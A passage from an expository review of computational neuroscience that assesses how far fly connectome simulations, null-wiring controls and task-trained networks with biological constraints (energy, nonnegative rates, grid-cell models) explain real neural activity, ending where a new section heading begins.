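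The usual control is a null wiring, a shuffled or rewired version of the connectome. If the model works with the real wiring and fails with the null, researchers conclude that the wiring matters. The strength of this evidence depends on what the shuffle preserves and on how the modeller chose values for the many quantities that a connectome leaves out.

### A spiking model of the fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the fly connectome into a network of 127,400 LIF neurons. With time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts, each neuron follows

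20 dV/dt = −(V + 52) + g

5 dg/dt = −g

The neuron rests at −52 mV and spikes at −45 mV, then resets and does not respond to input for 2.2 ms. When another neuron spikes, g changes 1.8 ms later by 0.275 × n, where n is the number of synapses between the two cells. It increases if the sending neuron is excitatory and decreases if it is inhibitory.

A connectome does not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so Shiu and colleagues relied on software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images. They treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and all other transmitters, including dopamine and serotonin, as excitatory. They took almost all the model's other values from earlier fly studies. The only free parameter was the voltage each synapse contributes, which they set to 0.275 mV so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron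 that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

Solving the two equations shows that one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 mV, about 9 ms after it arrives. A resting neuron therefore fires only if roughly 160 synapses act at the same moment.

#### How well the predictions held up

With the real wiring, the simulated sugar neurons activated MN9 in every run. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, only 1 of 100 simulated networks activated it.

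The researchers then compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for the movement that MN9 causes. Of the 11 types that the model predicted would cause the movement, 10 did, as did 4 of the 95 that it predicted would not. So 95% of the predictions were correct, but because only 14 types caused the movement, a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87%. Over all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the light-activation screen, the figure was 84%, which is the better guide to the model's accuracy.

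Researchers had thought that one class of taste neuron, called Ir94e, attracted flies to low levels of salt. In the model, however, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop its response to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons stopped that response completely. Experiments on flies confirmed both results. In a circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this. When three inhibitory neurons were silenced in the model, the other group also activated the cell strongly, but nobody has tested this in a fly.

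Changing the free parameter by 30% lowered the accuracy only to 85% or 88%. The assumption about glutamate mattered more. When the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9.

The model's errors mostly involved inhibitory or neuromodulatory neurons. No neuron in the model fires without input, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. In a living fly, a neuron called Phantom may trigger feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which the model cannot reproduce. Another cell, Usnea, probably signals with neuropeptides, since blocking their processing in that cell made flies behave as if it had been silenced. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, notes that such a simulation copies the wiring but assumes the dynamics and runs in a single state.

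### Adding the nerve cord and a body

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same equations to a connectome that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Their network has 172,433 neurons and uses Shiu and colleagues' value for every parameter.

Their null wiring kept each neuron's sign (excitatory or inhibitory) and its number of inputs and outputs, but changed its partners. One way to build it is to take two connections, A to B and C to D, replace them with A to D and C to B, and repeat this many times. This null wiring is a stricter control than shuffling connection strengths across the whole brain, because the most connected neurons stay the most connected.

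Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose roles in behaviour biologists already know. A pathway passed if the signal reached its target with the real wiring but not with the null wiring, and if it met a criterion for the animal's behaviour that the researchers had written down in advance. Seven passed. In general, a pathway carried the signal if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses.

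Some of the failures are due to information the connectome lacks. The giant fibre, which triggers a fly's escape jump, makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the neuron that drives the jump, and it could not activate that neuron in the model. In the fly, gap junctions also connect the two cells. Adding a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side restored the pathway. A pathway that passed could still have the wrong effect. DNa02, a steering neuron, turns a walking fly towards its own side by shortening the strides of the legs there. The simulated nerve cord is silent at rest, so DNa02 had no activity to reduce and instead increased the drive to those legs, which turned the simulated fly the other way.

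The model matched real flies least well on smell. In a fly, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main cells of the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours. In the model it activated 68%, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. Two groups of neurons earlier in the pathway were exciting each other. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the response into a realistic range.

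#### What the hand-written rules contribute

Minnick and colleagues also connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of a fly's body, and placed it in arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. The fly with the real wiring reached 95% of the sources. The rewired fly reached 18%, and a random walk at the same speed reached 7%.

The network steered the fly only with the help of two hand-written rules that joined it to the body. One converted odours and approaching objects into sensory firing, and the other converted the network's output into movement. The movement rule calculated each turn from the difference in odour between the fly's left and right sides, then scaled it by a single number from the network, the balance between mushroom-body outputs that favour approach and those that favour avoidance. When the researchers held that number constant at its usual value in a smaller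 arena with three sources, the rewired fly reached 2.55 sources on average, and a fly with no mushroom body reached all three. The wiring therefore helped the fly find odours mainly by keeping this number high enough. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that this recovery does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

The simulated fly could also learn to avoid an odour when punishment signals weakened the output synapses of active Kenyon cells. But the unmodified network learned almost as much from punishment without any odour, because its Kenyon cells were firing anyway. Learning depended on the odour only after the researchers weakened the overactive synapses.

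### Training what the connectome leaves out

Another approach is to find the missing parameters by training the model on a task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Many of the real cells do not spike, so the model neurons have a continuous voltage. Nearly all have one compartment. Each synapse passes on a signal only when the sending cell's voltage is above a threshold.

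The connectome supplied the wiring and, for each pair of connected cell types, the relative strengths of the connections between their cells. The researchers had to estimate the remaining 734 parameters, which were each type's time constant and resting voltage and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

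Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate the direction and speed of motion in film clips. A small decoder computed the estimate from the network's activity at the current instant only, so the network itself had to compare the present image with past ones. Backpropagation adjusted the parameters to reduce the error, and the training used no recordings of neural activity. The researchers trained 50 such models and compared the best ten with 26 earlier studies of real neurons.

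Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening. The models' median prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types where it was known. The models also correctly predicted that two groups of neurons, T4 and T5, respond to motion in particular directions.

The researchers then removed parts of the information to measure what each contributed:

- With the full connectome but random parameters, the models still predicted preferences for light and dark well, but did poorly on the direction of motion.
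- Trained models that knew only which cell types connect predicted activity poorly.
- Trained models that knew which individual cells connect, but not the synapse counts, could predict which neurons detect direction but not which direction each prefers.

The LIF model of Shiu and colleagues, with almost nothing fitted, predicts roughly which neurons pass a signal on. The trained model of Lappalainen and colleagues predicts what each neuron responds to over time, but researchers can build such a model only for a circuit whose job they can state as a task.

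Even then, training on the task does not fully determine a model's predictions. The 50 trained models made different predictions for a cell type called T4c, which prefers upward motion in the fly. In one group of models it preferred upward motion, in another downward, and in a third it had no preference. The groups' average errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group's error was less than 0.4% lower than the downward group's. The upward and downward groups also differed in how two of T4c's input neurons responded to light, so recording from T4c or either input neuron would have ruled out one group.

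### Why the same wiring can behave differently

Two rate units that excite each other form a loop, in which each unit multiplies the signal it receives by a gain and sends it back. After ten steps, a signal shrinks to 35% of its original size if the gain is 0.9 and grows to 2.6 times its original size if the gain is 1.1. A connectome contains the loop but not the gain, so it cannot show whether a signal will decay or grow. The overactive odour circuit in Minnick and colleagues' model was a loop of this kind.

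Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how to recover the properties of neurons that a wiring diagram leaves out. They used one simulated network as a stand-in for the brain and gave a second network the same wiring, but not the neurons' gains or other individual properties. They trained the second network to match the activity of a few neurons in the first, then checked how well it matched the rest.

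Given the wiring, recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance. The number needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. Without the wiring, predictions for the unrecorded neurons failed. The connectome alone therefore does not determine activity, but it makes recordings far more informative. The test used a simulated network in place of a real brain, so the result assumes that the modeller has the right kind of model neuron and lacks only its parameter values.

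Lappalainen and colleagues found that wiring constrains neurons' activity more when connections are sparse. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained new networks on the same task with the same connections, but without copying the connection strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. When the new networks also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

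### What depends on the exact wiring

Some properties of a network follow from simple statistics, such as how many partners each neuron has. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) separated these from properties that depend on exactly which neurons connect to which. The model represented 2,825 neurons from the brain of a fly larva as rate units, with no training and no fitted properties for individual neurons. Therianos compared it with 1,000 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs and its total outgoing strength.

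The connectome's overall response was much the same as that of its rewired versions. One measure, which compares a network's largest amplification in a single step with its long-run gain, was 1.325 for the connectome, 1.309 on average for the rewired versions, and 2.079 for an unstructured random network. The rewiring preserves each neuron's outgoing strength, which partly explains why the first two values are close. When input was widespread, the number of independent activity patterns that the connectome could sustain was also close to the rewired average.

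The networks differed in where activity spread. When only a few neurons received input, activity in the connectome stayed within a fifth of the network, but it spread through two thirds of the rewired networks and all of the random one. The difference remained when the rewiring also preserved the number of connections between each pair of cell classes. The mushroom body also carried 44% of the weight in the connectome's four dominant activity patterns, compared with an average of 21%, and never more than 32%, in the rewired versions.

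A modeller who needs only the right overall gain could therefore use random wiring with matched statistics, but tracing where an odour signal goes requires the actual connections. Therianos did not compare the model with recordings from larvae, and used the same simple dynamics for every wiring, so the conclusions might change with different cell properties.

### How tuning can decide the comparison

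Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested this possibility directly. A modeller usually adjusts the unmeasured properties until the model with the real wiring works, then gives the same settings to the null wirings. If the nulls do worse, it may be because the wiring is worse, or because the settings suit a different network. Liu compared three procedures:

- **Shared tuning** keeps the settings at which the real wiring works and uses them for both the real and the null wiring.
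- **Separate tuning** finds the best settings for each wiring and compares the results.
- **Data-limited tuning** does the same, but allows only settings that agree with independent measurements.

The main test used a model of the mushroom body with 5,177 Kenyon cells and 96 output neurons. Dopamine neurons signal reward or punishment and weaken the synapses between active Kenyon cells and certain output neurons. The model learned 60 odours one after another, each randomly labelled good or bad, and Liu measured how often it still responded correctly at the end, with chance at 0.5. One null wiring shuffled the Kenyon cells' identities, so that each cell took over another's output connections. Liu ran each wiring with 200 combinations of seven unmeasured parameters.

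The real wiring scored 0.09 higher than this null under both shared and separate tuning, but 0.09 lower under data-limited tuning.

#### One unmeasured quantity

The reversal came from a single parameter, the mixture of Kenyon cell subtypes that respond to an odour. One of the three main subtypes, α′β′, makes up 917 of the 5,177 Kenyon cells (17.7%). In the model with the real wiring, the output connections of α′β′ cells were less useful than average for the task, so the score fell as their share of the active cells rose. In the null wiring, shuffling had mixed the output connections of all the subtypes, so it hardly mattered which subtypes were active.

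Tuning the real model until it learned therefore favoured settings with few active α′β′ cells. Tuning each model separately did not remove the problem, because the real wiring's best settings also had few active α′β′ cells. But experiments suggest that α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. When Liu allowed only settings that met this condition, the null wiring outperformed the real wiring.

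Imaging gives a more precise estimate. An odour activates about 10% of αβ cells, 30% of α′β′ cells and 7% of γ cells, so the number of active cells of each subtype is

- αβ: 0.10 × 1,771 ≈ 177
- α′β′: 0.30 × 917 ≈ 275
- γ: 0.07 × 2,489 ≈ 174

The α′β′ share is 275/626, or about 44%. When Liu ran the model with shares between 34% and 50%, the real wiring learned well at only one of 120 settings, and its final score was 0.51, close to chance. The shuffled wiring learned well at about a third of the settings.

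Flies learn odours with this wiring, so the result is evidence against the model. Liu suggests that the model may lack a mechanism, such as inhibition that affects the subtypes differently. Tuning the model until it worked had hidden the problem by producing settings that the imaging data rule out.

When the model left out differences in excitability between cell subtypes, only 2% to 8% of the active cells were α′β′, and the real wiring performed better under all three procedures. A modeller who left out those differences would have found a clear advantage for the real wiring without deliberately tuning anything.

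#### Which claims survived

For each comparison, the table gives the real wiring's score minus the null's. For the head-direction circuit, there were no independent measurements to limit the settings.

| Feature of the real wiring | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Data-limited tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cell outputs, against shuffled identities | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Kenyon cell outputs, against rewired connections | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
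| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Head-direction memory, against a rewired circuit | +0.72 | +0.61 | no data |

The claim about dopamine held in all three procedures. Learning was worse when Liu mixed the reward and punishment pathways, and the mixed version did not do better in any of the 200 settings.

The claim about head direction held up under the two procedures that Liu could apply. In this circuit, a patch of activity on a ring of neurons marks the direction the fly is facing, and it persists in darkness. The real wiring maintained the patch at 42% of 400 settings, while the rewired circuits never did. However, Liu varied only a few parameters for the whole circuit. Liu also cites other work in which shuffled wiring could hold a heading after training adjusted each neuron's gain, though not on a ring.

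The reversal for the Kenyon cells appeared again with new parameter settings and newly shuffled wirings, with a data-limited difference of −0.07. The difference shrank to −0.03 when rewiring could only swap connections between neighbouring cells. Few settings both agreed with the data and let the model with the real wiring learn, so the direction of the reversal is more certain than its size.

#### Why shared tuning favours the real wiring

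Suppose two wirings are equally good on average. Their scores vary between settings with standard deviation σ, and the two sets of scores have correlation ρ. A modeller keeps only the settings at which one of them, labelled "real", scores above some cut-off. On these settings, if the scores follow a bell curve, the "real" wiring will appear better by

σ(1 − ρ)λ

where λ is the average distance of the kept scores above the overall mean, in standard deviations. Let σ be 0.1 and ρ be 0.5. If the modeller keeps the better half of the settings, λ is 0.80 and the false advantage is 0.04. If only the best tenth survive, λ is 1.75 and the false advantage is 0.09.

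Liu tested whether selection alone could produce the advantage by treating one shuffled wiring as real and comparing it with other shuffled wirings. In the mushroom body, the false advantage was only about 0.02, so selection alone cannot explain the Kenyon cell result. In the head-direction circuit, it reached 0.18 for one kind of shuffle, compared with a measured advantage of 0.42.

Another test, using Lappalainen and colleagues' trained visual models, showed that a wiring can suit a task and still score badly with parameters inherited from another wiring. Liu rotated every connection in the models by 180 degrees. The rotated network can do with an upside-down film what the original does with an upright one, so it has a solution with an error of about 5.36, close to the real network's 5.25. But when Liu gave it the parameters that training had found for the real wiring, its error was 7.01.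 A network whose connections Liu had shuffled in space, which destroyed its filters for motion, had a lower error of 5.74. After 20,000 further steps of training, the rotated network still had a higher error than the shuffled one.

Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test used shared tuning, because they had set the synapse strength to suit the real wiring. Stronger synapses might have activated MN9 in more of the shuffled networks. This doesn't affect their 84% success rate, which comes from comparing the model with living flies, not with shuffled networks.

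### The "uploaded" fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of a simulated fly moving through a virtual world. ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026) quotes a description of the project that attributed the fly's behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The description contrasted this with a DeepMind model that used reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network by trial and error to earn a reward. Eon also wanted to emulate a mouse brain and eventually a human one.

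According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon combined three published resources: a fly brain connectome, a model of part of the visual system, and the NeuroMechFly body. These resources came from measurements of flies, but the company created the links between them with deep reinforcement learning, training the networks to walk like a fly.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus and one of Lappalainen's co-authors, objected that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published the details of its method, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the connectome contributed anything. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the LIF brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. He told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that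 he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also said the company had partly aimed to show that such work was exciting and no longer science fiction.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington released a control experiment, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). The team connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of the nematode *C. elegans*, which has no legs. Sensory signals from the fly's body entered the worm's network. A separate artificial network, trained by reinforcement learning to imitate real flies, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked realistically.

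The worm's wiring could not have evolved to move six legs, so the trained network must have supplied the skill. Realistic walking is therefore no evidence that a connectome in such a system works as it does in the animal. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even a small network has enough varied activity for a trained converter to turn into leg movements. The sphinx shows that the video could have looked much the same if Eon's connectome had contributed nothing, though it does not show that this was the case.

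Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by training nothing between the network and the body, but they had to write the steering rule themselves. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did train their controller, which had the structure of the fly connectome. They used reinforcement learning to teach it to move a simulated fly, and found that it needed less training than controllers with other structures. This comparison is more informative than a video of one successful simulated fly, but it measures how well a wiring suits a training method. Real flies do not learn to walk by that method, so the advantage may not reflect what the connections do in the animal.

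## Networks trained on tasks with a few biological constraints

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain, so modellers who want to explain mammalian neurons often have to leave out the wiring too. One way is to take a generic network of rate units, impose one or two biological constraints, such as requiring firing rates to be non-negative, and train it on a task the animal can do. The modeller then checks whether single units in the trained network respond like the animal's neurons. If they do, the model has reproduced those responses without dendrites, ion channels, spikes or a connectome.

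Whittington and Dorrell (2026) base a general thesis on such results in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* They hold that the brain's algorithms, in Marr's sense, depend heavily on its being a brain, but that "surprisingly few details matter". Some biological details constrain the algorithm by ruling out procedures the brain could otherwise have used. Others only serve it, by keeping the hardware working whatever procedure it runs. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon serves the algorithm, since any program can run on it, but finite memory constrains the algorithm, since some programs won't fit. Whittington and Dorrell count ion channel redundancy, which keeps neurons working when the temperature changes, as a detail that serves the algorithm. They count local learning as a constraint. If a synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, the brain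 probably can't use exact backpropagation.

Whittington and Dorrell also guess that some details matter less in most cases known so far, including ion channels, spiking, dendrites, glia, plasticity rules, oscillations, the balance of excitation and inhibition, gene expression, and the signalling pathways inside cells. They suggest that cortical layers, local microcircuits, neurotransmitters and neuromodulation affect how neurons carry out an algorithm but not which algorithm they carry out. They allow exceptions, such as neurons that compute with spike times. The serotonin neurons of the raphe may be another, because in simulations a single potassium current determined whether the population could signal a rate of change from rest. Plasticity rules are an odd inclusion, because the essay uses local learning as an example of a constraint, but Whittington and Dorrell set learning aside and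 concentrate on how the finished network works.

The two constraints they emphasise most are that firing rates cannot fall below zero and that spikes and strong synapses use energy.

### Two variables and two neurons

A network can usually perform the same computation in many ways. Suppose two neurons have to represent two variables, such as an animal's position on a track and the brightness of the light. Each neuron could represent one variable, or each could represent a different mixture of the two, which the neurons that receive their output could undo with suitable synaptic weights. Both arrangements suit the task equally well.

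Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, showed that energy can favour one of them. Let the variables x and y vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A firing rate cannot be negative, so each neuron needs a constant added to its signal. With one variable per neuron, the rates are

r₁ = x + 1

r₂ = y + 1

If energy use is measured as the average squared firing rate, it equals the variance of the rate plus the square of its mean. The variance of x is 1/3 and the mean rate is 1, so each neuron uses 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, and the pair uses 8/3.

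Now mix the variables equally, which amounts to rotating the code by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (x + y)/√2 + √2

r₂ = (x − y)/√2 + √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the variance at 1/3, but (x + y)/√2 can fall as low as −√2, so the constant has to be √2 instead of 1. Each neuron then uses 1/3 + 2 = 7/3 units of energy and the pair uses 14/3, which is 75% more energy for the same information. For a rotation by any angle θ, the total energy is 8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|, which is lowest when each neuron represents a single variable.

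The theory therefore predicts neurons tuned to single variables, and the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, contains some. Its grid cells respond to the animal's location, and its object-vector cells fire when the animal is at a certain distance and direction from an object. Whittington and colleagues trained a network to predict both locations and objects, and changed the objects' positions between environments. Some units developed grid-like responses that did not depend on the objects, and others had responses that moved with the objects. When the researchers allowed negative firing rates, every unit had irregular responses and the two groups did not form.

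#### When mixing is cheaper

Mixing requires extra activity because x and y sometimes reach their lowest values together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when this matters. Suppose that |x| + |y| never exceeds 1, so that one variable is always near zero when the other is extreme, and that all allowed combinations are equally likely. The lowest value of (x + y)/√2 is now −0.71, so the mixed code needs a constant of only 0.71. The variance of each signal is 1/6. The total mean squared activity of the mixed pair is 2 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 4/3, while the separate pair still needs constants of 1 and has a total of 2 × (1/6 + 1) = 7/3.

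The best code depends on whether extreme combinations of values occur. In one dataset, removing a single extreme data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. In larger trained networks, removing the extreme combinations caused much more mixing than introducing correlations that left them in place.

This may explain a conflict between two experiments from 2019. Grid cells shifted their firing towards rewarded places in one experiment but did not always do so in the other. Where the shift occurred, the animals repeatedly ran the same routes between rewards, so location and reward no longer varied independently. The explanation fits both results, but the theorists already knew them when they proposed it.

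#### A correction to the proof

The proof applies only to linear codes, in which each neuron's rate is a straight-line function of the variables. The published version's main theorem omitted this restriction. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, Whittington and colleagues issued a correction with a counterexample. It uses two neurons for each mixture, one that fires when the mixture is positive and one that fires when it is negative, instead of adding a constant. The four neurons have a total penalty of 2/3, half that of the best linear code with output connections of the same total strength.

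This four-neuron code uses the same energy at every angle of rotation, so minimizing energy does not favor neurons tuned to single variables. The exception is plausible because real nervous systems use opposed pairs, such as the fly's visual neurons for brightening and darkening. The evidence that nonlinear networks also separate their variables comes from simulations, in which the last layers of a deep network separated the variables while the early layers mixed them.

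### Energy and the choice of algorithm

The separate and mixed codes give the rest of the network the same information, so the two-neuron example concerns how neurons carry out a computation. Whittington and Dorrell use another example, a variant of exclusive-or from a 2025 study by Devon Jarvis and colleagues, to argue that constraints can also change the algorithm. Two inputs each take the value 1 or −1, and the network must report whether they are the same. A third input is Δ if the other two match and −Δ if they differ, so it is enough on its own to give the answer.

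A network can solve this task with two hidden units that respond only to the third input, or with four hidden units that each respond to one combination of all the inputs. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 4/Δ for the two-unit solution and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the four-unit solution. When Δ is 0.5, the penalties are 8.0 and 5.3, so the four-unit solution has the lower penalty. When Δ is 1, they are 4.0 and 4.6, so the two-unit solution does. The penalties are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82.

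Someone recording from the hidden units could tell which algorithm the network was using, but not why. Jarvis and colleagues had already derived the same switching point from a different cause, the speed at which a network learns each solution.

### Grid cells

Grid cells are the main test of the thesis. A grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches one of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same pattern, shifted to different positions, and a rat has a handful of modules with different spacings.

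*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that grid cells support path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. For example, genetically altered mice with disrupted grid cells were worse at path integration, although their other spatial cells were intact.

A one-dimensional example shows why modules suit this job. Suppose three modules have 3, 4 and 5 cells, and their patterns repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps along a track. The combination of active cells repeats only after 60 steps, so 12 cells distinguish 60 positions. If each cell fired at only one position, it would take 60 cells to do the same. The code is also easy to update, because a step to the right moves the activity one cell along in every module, wherever the animal is.

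#### The dispute over trained networks

Starting in 2018, several groups reported that networks trained to path-integrate developed grid-like units. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues found in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that hexagonal grid cells appeared in networks with nonnegative firing rates, and they offered a mathematical explanation. Path integration and this one constraint seemed to account for the unusual firing patterns of grid cells.

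In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often this happens. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the type of network, the training method and the form in which the networks had to report their position. Most networks learned the task, with errors below 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units. This was even though one such unit was enough for a network to count as a possible success, and the search concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before.

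Whether grid cells appeared depended largely on the form of output the networks were trained to produce. Networks trained to output coordinates developed none. Other networks were trained to activate output units that represented place cells, each with a bump of activity around its own location. These networks developed grid-like units only when each bump had a ring of inhibition around it, which real place cells lack.

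The ring matters because it changes which component of each bump is strongest. In a plain bump, the strongest component is a constant level, which has no spacing. In one dimension, subtracting a second bump that is twice as wide and half as tall cancels the constant level, and the strongest remaining component is a wave that repeats every 6.5 standard deviations of the central bump. Targets like this favour units whose activity repeats at that spacing, so the programmer has built a grid spacing into the training.

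Schaeffer and colleagues' other results support this interpretation:

- The spacing of the grid-like units increased with the width of the target bump, and nearly every network had only one module.
- When the output units had several bumps of different sizes, as real place cells do, the networks tracked position just as well but the grid cells disappeared.
- Some earlier papers described one target function while their code used another. Networks trained on the function as described did not form grids.
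- Among 1,086 networks in the range where theory predicted grids, only one did as well as the best earlier networks. Two others with identical settings but different random seeds did badly.

They concluded that such networks would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if researchers had not already known about them.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, repeating that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration. A second reply from Schaeffer's group that year, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, concluded that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from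 those in trained networks.

#### Which constraints are enough

Dorrell and Whittington do not think sensitivity to parameters refutes the theory, since the brain could use the right ones. They consider the inhibitory ring a more serious problem, because the theory depends on it and there is no evidence for it in real place cells. Without path integration, this approach also produces units whose grids have different orientations, whereas the grids in a real module share the same orientation.

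They compared codes for position that had to be nonnegative and keep total activity fixed, when neurons were scarce. They varied whether the code had to allow path integration and how the objective rewarded the network for representing different places differently. A linear objective keeps rewarding the network for separating two places that are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear one stops once they are distinct.

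| Objective | Best code without path integration | Best code with path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

If there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in all four cases. Nonnegative firing and limited energy are therefore not enough to produce grid cells, and neither is efficient coding of position. The number of neurons and exactly how the task is defined matter at least as much.

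Schaeffer later helped to train networks that had to path-integrate with nonnegative rates and keep different positions distinct, and these networks developed several grid-cell modules without any place-cell targets. The former opponents now broadly agree that a few constraints can produce grid cells. This supports Whittington and Dorrell's thesis, but researchers took years of argument to find the right constraints on the task, and they already knew that the result should be grid cells.

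#### The same cells, a different mechanism

Real grid cells seem to update their activity with the help of a second population of cells that respond to both location and direction of movement. These cells send their output to grid cells whose patterns are shifted in that direction, and connections estimated from spike timing match this arrangement. In standard trained networks, units that fire in parallel stripes instead track position along separate directions, and the network can path-integrate without its grid cells.

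Whittington and Dorrell's essay says that trained path integrators learned the same mechanism that flies and mammals use, but their review from the same month says that the brain and standard trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms. The review is the safer source because it examines the question in more detail. No model that starts from the task has yet reproduced hexagonal patterns, aligned modules, several spacings and the direction-sensitive cells together.

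### Heading direction and prefrontal memory

The heading-direction circuit gives the thesis stronger support, because the model came before the evidence. In the 1990s, theorists proposed a ring circuit like the one Liu simulated, with two further populations that push the patch of activity left or right as the animal turns. Researchers later found such a circuit in fruit flies. The original models used simple units without dendrites or ion channels. However, the theorists chose the connections by hand, so their success does not show that training a network under a few constraints would produce the same circuit. The circuit also depends on its wiring, since Liu's rewired versions could not hold a heading.

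For memory, the network's architecture matters most. Networks trained to remember arbitrary sequences develop "slots", separate patterns of activity for the first item, the second item and so on, which resemble activity in the prefrontal cortex. Networks that also have an external memory store instead learn a path-integration strategy like that of the hippocampal region. Whittington and Dorrell also use the range argument to explain when the slots are independent of one another, but the work they cite for this was still in preparation.

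### What matching responses can show

Schaeffer and colleagues raise a general objection to inferring the brain's objective from a trained network. Different objectives can lead to the same solution, so matching neural responses does not reveal which objective the brain follows. One objective can also have several solutions, so a network trained on the right objective may still have units that don't match the brain's neurons. They expect a model to match single neurons only if it includes the constraints that led the brain to one solution over another. Whittington and Dorrell agree, and propose nonnegativity and energy use as two of those constraints.

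Statistical comparisons with recordings can make a match look stronger than it is. An earlier study had found that networks of the disputed kind predicted the activity of mouse entorhinal neurons almost as well as recordings from other mice did, even though these networks had few grid cells and were trained on unrealistic targets. The method fitted each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the activity of many network units. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that networks with more varied activity predicted better simply because they gave the fitting procedure more to combine. Across several kinds of network, those with more varied activity did predict the mouse neurons better, which they called preliminary evidence. A similar problem arose with the digital sphinx, in which a trained converter turned a worm's wiring into the walk of a fly.

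*On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience* (Duarte, Al-Hejji and colleagues, 2026) defends highly simplified networks that learn from rewards. One of its examples is a 2018 network by Andrea Banino and colleagues with grid-like units. This example is weak, because Sorscher's group found the units' hexagonal patterns indistinguishable from smoothed noise. In a stronger example, the model suggested what to look for in the brain before anyone had recorded it. AI researchers had found it useful for a network to predict a range of possible rewards instead of a single average, and Will Dabney and colleagues then looked for this kind of code in mouse brains and found it.

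Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Testing it requires knowing what a brain area computes and which algorithm it uses, and researchers who study vision often know neither. Most of the evidence comes from the hippocampal region and the prefrontal cortex. Even there, a good match shows only that a model can produce certain responses without dendrites or neuromodulation. To learn whether those details constrain the algorithm, researchers would have to add them to the same network, train it on the same task and see whether it solved the task differently.

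### Tiny networks and Centaur

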